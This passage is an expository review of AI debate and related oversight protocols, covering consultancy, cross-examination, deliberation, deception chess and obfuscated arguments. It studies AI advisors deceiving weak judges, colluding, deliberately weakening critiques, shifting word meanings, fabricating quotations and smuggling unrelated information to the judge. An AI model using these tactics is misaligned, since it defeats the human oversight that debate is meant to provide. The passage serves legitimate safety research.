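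Kenton and colleagues took a first look at free choice in 2024. In their "open consultancy", the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In "open debate", one debater did so and the other had to argue for the opposite answer. They selected existing conversations in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer, rather than running new ones. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 88% of questions about texts hidden from the judge, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

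On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. But when the advisor had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in debate, though they also made somewhat more mistakes there when it had chosen the right one. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the advisor's answer was right or wrong.

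That is a serious weakness for training, despite the good overall accuracy. A judge who accepted everything would be right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, but the advisor would learn nothing from the verdicts. Still, these results don't test Roger's proposal, because nobody had trained the model to choose the side it could argue best. Kenton and colleagues also warn that tuning for honesty may have made their models poor advocates for wrong answers.

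### A critic who must object

An advisor that chooses its own side can still face an opponent. The researcher who defended the coin toss also pointed out that debate training can reward a model for choosing an answer that will hold up in the debate, and the DeepMind runs worked this way.

The main argument for compulsory opposition is that it may expose errors both advisors share. Alice and Bob were the same model, so if she misread a problem, he was likely to misread it too. A critic who must object has to search for a weakness and may find the misreading, whereas one who is free to agree has no reason to look further. However, Bob may instead attack a sound step without addressing the real error.

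The drawback of having a critic always object is that the mere presence of an objection is no longer informative. Suppose a quarter of solutions are wrong, and a candid critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. An objection from this critic raises the probability that a solution is wrong from 25% to 57%, even if the judge doesn't understand it. If the critic always objects, the probability stays at 25% until the judge can assess what the objection says, which weak judges are bad at.

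However, allowing a critic to concede isn't enough to make it candid. Bob almost stopped conceding regardless of what his prompt said, and allowing draws did no better than having no critic. The developer would need to know which solutions are correct in order to reward him for conceding at the right times.

### Replacing opposition with deliberation

Jiang and colleagues removed the requirement that advisors argue against each other. In their protocol, disagreement resolution, two advisors first answer a multiple-choice question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the better argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each advisor then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and reports its confidence. They stop when they agree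 or after five turns. The judge sees their latest answers and reasoning, and may reject an answer they agree on.

They tested this on graduate-level and other expert questions from three benchmarks, with a capability gap between advisors and judges. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The sample contained only questions on which the advisors initially disagreed and one of them was right, 620 cases across two pairs of advisors. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

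| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after two separate consultancies | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger advisor's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisors, judge and benchmark, and in eight of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. But the margin reflects debate's poor performance as much as the strength of disagreement resolution. Choosing between the two initial answers at random would have given 50% accuracy, since one of them was always right. With GPT-4o and Claude, two consultants who never spoke to each other helped the judge more than two who deliberated. Overall, always taking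 the stronger advisor's first answer would have given slightly better results than the judge achieved after either protocol.

A further check by Jiang and colleagues is more favourable to deliberation. They discarded questions until each advisor in a pair was right about half the time, so always following the same one would give only about 50% accuracy. Deliberation still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. Averaged equally across combinations, judges were right about 59% of the time after deliberation and 42% after debate. The advisors therefore learned something from each other, and the weaker one did not just defer to the stronger.

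The judge contributed very little, because the advisors reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and, in the published counts, the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreements. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which an advisor that had the right answer gave it up. GPT-4o gave way especially easily, switching sides in 86% of its moves (from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%), so the outcome depended largely on Claude. The advisors' reported confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because they were often highly confident in both.

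*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* also contains a proof that deliberation beats debate when the judge is weak enough. A judge with no skill is right half the time in a debate. After deliberation, the chance that both advisors hold the correct answer is at least

1 − 8β,

where β is the larger of the two advisors' mean squared errors in confidence. This is above one half only if β is below 1/16. But the experimenters counted "high" confidence as 0.75, so even an advisor that was always right and always highly confident would have an error of (1 − 0.75)², or exactly 1/16. On that scale the bound can never favour deliberation, and the case for it has to rest on the experiment.

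That experiment also suggests that the benefit of deliberation over debate depends on the judge. When Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided accuracy, deliberation was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge and about 3 points worse for the other two. They tested this with only one pair of advisors. Presumably, a stronger judge learns more from seeing the advisors disagree than from seeing an agreement that hides their dispute.

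### Shared errors and collusion

Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the advisors disagreed, so the comparison leaves out cases where both advisors started with the same wrong answer. Compulsory opposition should help most in those cases, because a critic who must object would at least attack the answer, while the study's protocol would have no disagreement to resolve.

Collusion would look the same to the judge, but the advisors would be deliberately coordinating to win approval for an answer they know is wrong. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward in 2018 because of this danger. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisors follow their instructions, and write that debate and deliberation are similarly vulnerable if they don't. Similar vulnerability is plausible in their experiment, which prompted models without training them, so neither protocol rewarded an advisor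 for exposing the other. Under zero-sum training, however, a colluding debater can gain by breaking the arrangement.

Even then, a critic could deliberately raise an objection that the proposer can easily answer. Roger points out that opposed debaters won't necessarily try to beat each other, because training only reinforces successful actions they have already tried. If every critique Bob tried in training was deliberately weak, there would be no stronger critique to reinforce. Debaters could also deliberately lose a few important debates. Training should eventually remove this habit, but Roger warns that this might happen too late.

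Jiang and colleagues leave training with disagreement resolution to future work. The judge's approval would be a poor training reward, because judges who accept almost every agreement would reward the advisors for agreeing even when they are wrong.

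## Recording what advisors say and rerunning them

An advisor can argue for a wrong answer without saying anything plainly false. It can use a vague term and decide what the term meant once it knows which part of its argument is under attack. Researchers at OpenAI saw this tactic in 2019, in debates between people, and responded with a rule that lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent.

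*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates, which were about short physics puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with new questions.

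The researchers then tried a stricter format, in which each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim. This made questions harder to dodge, but it also exposed how hard it is to define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, the limit for each argument.

### One word for two quantities

One debate was about what happens when air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and so displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow. The tub does not overflow, but the wrong step in the argument is surprisingly hard to identify.

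Suppose the ice weighs 900 kg and the weight of the air is negligible. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, so 900 litres of the iceberg are below the waterline, say 700 litres of ice and 200 litres of air. When water replaces the air, the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are submerged.

| What "displacement" counts | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
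|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submerged ice only | 700 litres | 900 litres | Yes | Not if the submerged air shrinks by as much |
| Submerged ice and air | 900 litres | 900 litres | No | Yes |

If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest one says it meant the ice. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest one says it meant the ice and the air together. Neither meaning supports both steps, but the next round covers only one step, so the judge never sees the two defences together. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

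The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but the explanation is long and hard for the judge to follow, and in practice it did not work reliably. The judge cannot simply punish vagueness either, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and is vague too. A direct question would be enough if "displacement" had only two possible meanings, but it could also refer to the weight of the ice, or to the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water. Each clarification also uses words that may need clarifying themselves. If two meanings are still possible when the space runs out, the dishonest debater can choose between them.

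### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination, as Barnes and colleagues use the word, means questioning a copy of a debater restored to an earlier point, with no memory of what anyone said later. It works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks the statement and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
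3. The system restores the copy, which answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and compare the answers.
5. The opponent decides what to attack, and may quote a question and answer to the judge as part of its argument.

With a language model, the restored copy is the same model reading a transcript that ends at the statement. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

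In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers only the ice or both the ice and the air. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increased. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasive replies. Barnes and colleagues think a debater that refuses to commit to a claim under questioning should be unable to rely on it later, since the opponent can quote the refusal.

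A debater that remembered the whole debate would know which step was under attack and would pick the meaning that protected it. *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, explains that the copy, which lacks this memory, does not know which branch of the argument the debate went on to explore. It therefore has to choose a meaning without knowing which one will be convenient.

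The copy could choose at random, but repeated questions would expose this. If it answers "only the ice" with probability q each time, the chance that ten independent answers all agree is

q¹⁰ + (1 − q)¹⁰.

The chance of avoiding a contradiction is about 0.2% when q is one half and 35% when q is 0.9. For a 90% chance, the copy has to give the same answer about 99% of the time, so it is practically committed to that answer.

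The same arithmetic also disadvantages honest debaters who occasionally slip. A debater that misstates its meaning once in a hundred answers has an almost 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten answers. The rules let the questioner choose which answer to show the judge, so a single slip could look like a lie. Showing the judge all ten answers would probably be fairer, though they would take longer to read.

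Barnes and colleagues also give an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The count of two is right if this range includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice, because it also belongs to the lower half. The honest debater asks a copy to define "between" in mathematical symbols. The copy answers that the numbers must be greater than 5 and at most 10. This excludes 5 and leaves 7 as the only prime in the range, so the honest debater now knows to dispute the count.

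Cross-examination tests whether a debater's answers agree with each other, but a false story can be consistent. In that case, the rule only forces the dishonest debater to keep making the same false claim, which the honest debater can then attack. The judge still has to recognise that the claim is false.

### Problems for training

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest, so that good evidence of a lie settles the debate. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false but argue that it is harmless in theory, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this rule, honesty is the best strategy regardless of how the judge treats two liars. In training, however, both debaters may begin by saying some false things. If the judge's verdicts reward only perfect honesty, neither debater gains by becoming slightly more honest, and training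 may never reach the honest strategy. One commenter replied that the more blatant liar will usually be caught first, which would favour the more honest debater. But this depends on how judges treat lies on minor points, since a debater caught in one will call it irrelevant.

Another difficulty is that both debaters are copies of one model. A dishonest debater does best if its earlier copies all give the same answers and its opponent, which reasons exactly as it does, cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they have no private way to agree on one. Teammates who choose at random often fail to match, and their opponents can work out and beat any rule they follow instead. The researchers suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair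 of strategies where neither side would gain by switching, and that training on it might therefore be unstable.

They write that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical cases, but they don't compare judges' accuracy with and without it. The 2020 report still lists it as their solution to ambiguity, but by then their main concern was obfuscated arguments, which cross-examination does not solve.

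### Human teams in place of copies

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues used substitutes for rerunning in their human debates. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may go back to the relevant round. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debate restarts from there. Once a debate finishes without further backtracking, both sides could predict all the answers they needed, which has the same effect as committing to them in advance. But a losing debater could keep going back forever, so this version depends on debaters acting in good faith.

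The other substitute uses teams of two. Suppose Alice and Anna play against Bob and Ben. Anna and Ben leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. Alice and Bob can explain what they mean in notes that both of them can read but the judge cannot. In round 5, Alice asks Bob what he meant by something in round 2. She suspects that his answer depends on what has happened since, so she challenges him. Ben reads the debate and the notes up to round 2 and answers the same question. Anna then reads the whole debate, sees both answers without names, and guesses which is Ben's. If she is right, Alice's team wins.

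If Bob changed his meaning to escape an attack, his answer should suit round 5 better than Ben's does, and Anna can tell them apart. If Bob's notes were clear, the two answers should look alike. The researchers had not tested this version when they published it, and commenters soon found loopholes:

- When the answers look alike, Anna still guesses correctly half the time. A team with only a 20% chance of persuading the judge can raise its chances to 50% with a groundless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate.
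- If identical answers cancel the challenge, a team can still use a challenge to bring in a partner who has read everything and may see a better way to continue.
- If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team can use it up early, before the honest team needs it.

One commenter proposed that Alice ask only yes-or-no questions and win if Bob and Ben disagree. This removes the need for Anna and leaves no coin toss to exploit. But Alice could ask about something so obscure that two honest teammates might well disagree, or Bob and Ben could agree to always answer yes. Randomly reversing the question, so that one of them hears "is it a dog?" and the other "is it not a dog?", would defeat the always-yes strategy unless they could recognise the reversal.

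Yes-or-no questions also miss some evasions. In a word-guessing game, a cheat can keep switching to another word that fits all the answers so far. Because the answers stay consistent, only asking for the word itself would expose the cheat. A human partner can also tell that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing when the difference doesn't matter, but a simple comparison of the answers could not.

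By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a simpler rule, in which a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers cross-examination questions about it. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, and the team has a good reason to write clear notes. But a teammate who knows the subject may still guess the most likely objection and plan for it without seeing the later debate, and a restored AI copy could presumably do the same.

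### What forgetting adds in theory

In the mathematical model, ordinary debate can settle the problems in PSPACE and no others. A computer can find the result of perfect play by searching all possible debates one at a time, which takes about as much memory as a single transcript. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Researchers generally believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

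A colouring problem shows why forgetting helps. Suppose a short computer program describes a map with 2²⁰⁰ regions, and Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. She cannot write out the colouring, so the judge asks her for the colours of two neighbouring regions. If Alice remembers her first answer, she can name a different colour for the second region even when no valid colouring exists. If two copies of Alice answer separately, neither knowing what the other was asked, they have to rely on a colouring fixed in advance. When no valid colouring exists, the one they fixed must give at least two neighbours the same colour. Bob has unlimited computing power and can predict the copies' answers, so he tells the judge which two regions to ask about.

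Barnes and colleagues use a longer example, a computation of 2ⁿ steps in which the computer's memory always contains more data than the judge could read. The dishonest debater reports a false final result. If the memory were small, the dishonest debater would have to state its contents halfway through, and the debate could find the error by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, as in the game of counting primes. With a large memory, the dishonest debater can only describe the contents vaguely. After two moves, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. An enormous number of readings of the middle may fit either the start or the end, even if none fits both, so the honest debater cannot find the faulty half with any reasonable number of questions.

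A copy saved at the start of the debate removes this difficulty, because the honest debater can ask it about any bit of memory at any step. The answers the copy would usually give form a complete account of the computation, although nobody has written it down. Since this account ends in a false result, it contains a wrong step. The honest debater finds that step by binary search, and the judge checks the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits, the honest debater asks the copy about it, repeating the question if necessary, and shows the judge the contradiction.

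This only works if the honest debater knows what the copy would say. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because both debaters are the same model. A commenter objected that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters might share internal computations as well as parameters, for example as two outputs of one network, but that the details were still uncertain.

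### Games with forgetful players

Theorists had studied forgetful players long before AI debate. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) consider two players with unlimited computing power who argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question before a polynomial-time referee. The referee passes messages between the players and can withhold some. The players may choose their strategies at random at the start.

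A player has imperfect information if the referee withholds something, and imperfect recall if it cannot remember everything it has done and received. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, a survey of the field, summarises what the referee can settle in each case:

| What the players know and remember | Problems the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
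| Both remember everything they saw, but some moves are hidden | EXP |
| The player arguing for "yes" forgets, and the other does not | NEXP |
| The player arguing for "no" forgets, and the other does not | coNEXP |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and coNEXP is NEXP with the roles of "yes" and "no" reversed. The results for forgetful players hold under two definitions of a correct verdict. In the stricter one, the "yes" player must be able to win with a probability of at least two thirds when the answer is yes and must be held to at most one third when it is no. In the other, the dividing line is one half. Requiring reliable verdicts therefore doesn't reduce the additional power. For players who remember everything but cannot see everything, later work showed that under the stricter definition a single round reaches only PSPACE, while many rounds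 reach EXP.

This is the same jump to NEXP that Barnes and colleagues found, and it happens because a player that cannot remember its previous answers cannot adjust the next one to fit them. But the two settings differ. In cross-examination, each side can question earlier copies of the other, whereas the NEXP result covers games in which only the "yes" player forgets. For games in which both players forget, Feigenbaum and colleagues describe almost exactly what the referee can settle. The debaters in the main debate also keep their memories, and only the copies being questioned lose theirs.

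Forgetting makes it harder to say how such a game should be played. Game theorists treat a team whose members can't communicate freely as one player with imperfect recall, a description that also fits a debater and its saved copies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2024) analyses how hard it is to compute equilibria for such players under several definitions of equilibrium. This matters for the worry about rock-paper-scissors because the NEXP theorem is about what the best strategies would achieve, and a training algorithm still has to find them.

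The players in all these theorems have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters can only run polynomial-time computations, a judge can only trust conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. A prover writes a proof of polynomial length, and the checker verifies it in polynomial time with a small chance of error. A real debater cannot keep 2²⁰⁰ colours or an exponentially long computation in mind, so its copies have no complete account to report, and its opponent may not know where the error is.

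### Writing the whole argument first

A commenter on the 2020 report suggested a way to prevent shifting meanings that doesn't require copies. Each debater writes out its whole argument at the start, in language the judge can understand, and reads the other's. During the debate, both may quote short passages from these documents. If the dishonest debater has used a term in two senses, the honest one quotes both passages. If the honest debater says a statement has no support, the other must reply with the sentences that support it.

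One of the researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. The drawback is that the argument has to be written down, and debaters with limited computing power can only write arguments of polynomial length, so the method stays within MA. The researchers had hoped that a short debate could settle a question even if the full argument was exponentially large.

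Suppose, for example, that each claim in an argument rests on three others and the argument goes down ten levels. It would contain 88,573 claims, or about 2.7 million words at 30 words each. A language model could write that, and the judge would only need to read the quoted passages. With twenty levels, there would be more than five billion claims, and writing them all out would be far too expensive. A debate that follows one path would need only ten rounds for the first argument and twenty for the second.

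Cross-examination therefore saves a lot of writing, because the debater only has to spell out the parts its opponent asks about. But this does not help if the debater could not have written the other parts consistently. For realistic debaters, the gap between the two rules is much narrower than the gap between NEXP and MA. A written record is also easier to audit, and it avoids the problem that a copy, when questioned, may invent a definition the debater had never considered.

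If the developer has the resources to check the whole record, the debate may be unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano point out that both sides could then write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check every step. Debate is useful when the record is too long to check in full, or when checking each step takes a lot of work.

Theory also suggests that the judge needs to read only a little of a long record. In results from the 1990s that Feigenbaum surveys, if the players encode their moves suitably, a referee who tosses a few coins can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits from a transcript of any length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a procedure also called cross-examination, although nobody loses memory in it. One debater simulates the judge's computation step by step, the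 other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks it. For problems of size n, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of n. This saves the judge time, but debate can still settle essentially only the problems in PSPACE, whereas forgetting takes it further.

Even a simpler kind of record would have helped in some of the experiments. Barnes and colleagues let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge can trust that the number leads to the exact words. In the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Software that checked quotations would have blocked that bluff with little effort, although he could still have quoted her accurately and misrepresented what she meant.

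Debaters can also exploit ambiguity in the question. Barnes and Christiano therefore let them consult a question-definer, who rules on what the question means but sees neither the debate nor the answer. The definer cannot favour one side's interpretation, for much the same reason that a restored copy cannot adjust its reply. The researchers saw this mainly as a fix for badly worded physics puzzles. A value-laden question such as "which of these two plans is right?" could remain ambiguous whatever the definer said, and the judge would still have to choose a plan.

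### Advice that nobody may test

A judge could also test the advice by trying it out. In chess, for example, a player who receives two conflicting recommendations could play out both on a spare board. In October 2023, a user called Zane on LessWrong, an online forum that covers AI risk among other topics, proposed a series of games that forbade this. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wanted to know whether people could let AI systems do their safety research when they can't tell if the systems are being truthful.

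In "deception chess", a weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three stronger players advise the weak one. One advisor is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The advisors explain their recommendations, and the player chooses each move.

Zane did not allow the advisors to use chess engines, because the experiment tested whether the player could judge an advisor's own reasoning, and an engine may find a good move without giving reasons that the advisor understands. Zane also ruled out test games, which a commenter had suggested. The advisors would have played full games against each other from the current position, and the player would have copied the winner's move. A liar could win such a game only by playing well, so the player would get a good move either way. Another suggestion was a prediction market in which advisors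 bet on positions and lost money when the moves they had praised turned out badly. Zane rejected both ideas because nobody can try a plan for advanced AI elsewhere, see whether it ends in disaster, and then decide what to do on Earth.

The ban is hard to enforce because advisors can play the game in words. For example, one advisor says that a rook move loses a piece, another replies that a queen move wins it back, and the first then refutes the queen move. One proposed remedy was to limit each advisor to a recommendation and a single answer to a question from the player, but this would also make it harder for the honest advisor to show why a bad suggestion fails. In the actual games, the advisors talked freely in a group chat.

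Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reported on the first game in November. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisors about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was the chess program Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Using the midpoints of these ranges and counting a draw as half a win, the standard rating formula gives Alex an expected score against it of about 9% without advice, and an advisor about 85%. Zane had wanted a larger difference between player and advisors.

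Alex won, but thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest advisor. According to *Deception Chess*, Alex mostly tried to judge the moves instead of the advisors, avoided positions that looked risky, and took agreement among all three advisors as a strong sign that a move was good. Alex found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. This supports a hope behind debate, that judging an argument is easier than producing one.

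However, the liars themselves gave Alex much of his help. They began by recommending good moves to gain his trust, and Aphyer planned to betray him later, but the computer blundered before he could. At move 21, Zane, the honest advisor, recommended a queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move but wanted to stop Alex from playing it, so he made up a warning that the queen would be trapped. Engine analysis after the game showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a possibly decisive mistake. Later, Zane suggested giving up positional advantages for a simpler winning endgame, but everyone distrusted the idea and Alex chose another move.

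The second game, unlike the first, ended in a loss. Max Thibodeaux was new to chess, his three advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and the opponent was the weaker Komodo 10. Max sometimes misread the notation and once moved the wrong pawn. At move 22, one of the liars, Blake Young, told him to capture a rook. The honest advisor, Conor Bekaert, insisted that this was a terrible mistake, but time was short and Max took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and was checkmated eleven moves later. He said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

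So Alex won while trusting the wrong advisor, and Max lost although he eventually identified both liars. Finding the honest advisor and making the right decision are evidently different tasks, at least when liars give good advice most of the time. Test games would therefore have been an unreliable way for Alex to choose an advisor, since Aphyer could have played well in them and lied afterwards. Testing each recommended move would have been safer, but Zane thought that kind of test would be impossible in the real case.

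Participants disagreed about how to interpret the second game. Zane regarded the confusion over notation and the shortage of time as flaws in the experiment. A commenter answered that people who rely on AI advice will also misread instructions and make elementary errors, and that good advisors must anticipate this. Others thought that a complete beginner would probably lose even with three honest advisors, so the result was weak evidence about deception. Zane was more worried that the advisors, unlike in the first game, could seldom discuss specific sequences of moves with Max and fell back on general principles. This made it harder for Conor to show why his suggestions were better. One commenter took this as a reason to doubt debate altogether, since both sides can appeal to general principles when the judge cannot follow the details.

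Two games can't settle this, because they differed in the player, the advisors, the opponent and the gap in skill, and no game had three honest advisors for comparison. Even if both had been fair trials of the same set-up, one win in two would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at the 95% confidence level. The computer opponents also didn't set traps for a human, so the liars had to talk the player into blunders. Zane considered using isolated chess puzzles, which would have produced more decisions per hour, but said later that he had never organised more than the two games. A reader has since suggested giving all five roles to language models with access to chess programs of different strengths, so that researchers could play hundreds of games and vary one rule at a time.

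## Restricting arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose a debater defends a wrong answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, one step is false, and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano described such obfuscated arguments in December 2020 and had no remedy for them. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem another way, but it has to guess which step to attack, so its chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 1,000. Narrowing the dispute by repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve its chances, because it has to guess the right half each time. Over ten halvings, it succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

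Cross-examination doesn't help, because a restored copy of the dishonest debater can't find the flaw either and can defend all 1,000 steps consistently.

The judge can barely distinguish the wrong argument from a correct one of the same length. Every step it checks in the correct argument holds up, and so does nearly every step in the wrong one. Occasional mistakes by the judge make the two even harder to tell apart. If the judge gets 1% of steps wrong, it will reject the disputed step in 1.0% of debates about the correct argument and about 1.1% of debates about the wrong one. Detecting that difference reliably would take well over 100,000 debates of each kind.

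Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. Later protocols enforce one of these two conditions.

### How to construct one

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly show that the number is not prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, picks a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If it could always tell, it could narrow the range repeatedly until it had factored the number.

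The dishonest debater can also copy the complaint, saying that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake even though neither debater can point to one. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors.

They also give a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

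1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If A is true, the second claim is false. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements that are as likely to be true as false. This produces four claims, and each is equally likely to be the one false claim. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims.

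Informally, the debater looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and would help prove the answer. If the answer is wrong, the subclaim should have about a 50% chance of being true. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated many false assumptions, from which almost anything follows.

Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could argue that its opponent's argument was suspiciously constructed. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for suspicion to be hard to justify. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and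 another won't, without being able to explain why to a judge who hasn't.

### Writing out every step

One way to make the flaw findable is to require that a person could check every step of the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses what such a debate can achieve when computing power is limited. In its protocol, the honest side must be able to win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements must also stay the same however long the argument is.

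A post on the method, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, describes the simplest version:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step requires human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

The post's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, and the review may involve hundreds of such judgements. Alice predicts what a person would decide in each case, Bob disputes one of her predictions, and a person only has to decide that case.

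This protocol resembles the written record discussed in the previous section, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated how much work it requires. If solving the problem takes T steps and S units of memory, the debaters need at most about T log T steps and the judge's side needs at most about S log T, with a constant number of human judgements. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any single step, so Bob can go through Alice's work and find the bad step.

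A full written record is no use when an argument that a person could check is too long to write down, even if an AI system can answer the question. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. The shortcut may take few steps, while an argument that a person could check might be as long as the data. To write such a record for software, a programmer would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers.

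Alice would write far less if she wrote out only the part under dispute. Suppose the shortcut takes 1,000 steps, and a person could check each one if Alice expanded it into 1,000 smaller steps. A full record would contain a million steps. If Alice writes out the shortcut and expands only the step Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But Bob has to pick from steps that neither debater may be able to verify, so the dishonest side can use obfuscated arguments again.

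#### When the judge is uncertain

People don't always give the same judgement, so the 2023 paper also has a version in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes. She and Bob then jointly generate a random number, which decides the answer according to that probability. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks she has misstated a probability.

This version works if small errors in the probabilities can't change the outcome much. If every probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kε, where K is a constant. In the protocol as restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the judge's side settles a dispute by collecting 192 · d² · log 100 judgements on the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. Even with K = 1, this is about 20 million judgements if the logarithm is natural.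 A practical version would presumably use far fewer, since constants in such proofs are seldom tuned, but the number grows with the square of K. An argument that fails if any of 1,000 steps fails can have a K of about 1,000. The rule therefore already penalises fragile arguments when judgement is uncertain.

Holland and colleagues argue that the protocol lets Alice pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Bob can't win over a tiny misstatement, so Alice can shift many probabilities slightly without losing. Each shift may reveal little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose that Bob also check for persistent shifts over several rounds, which limits this tactic but does not guarantee that the transcript conveys no unrelated information.

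#### Test questions with a known answer

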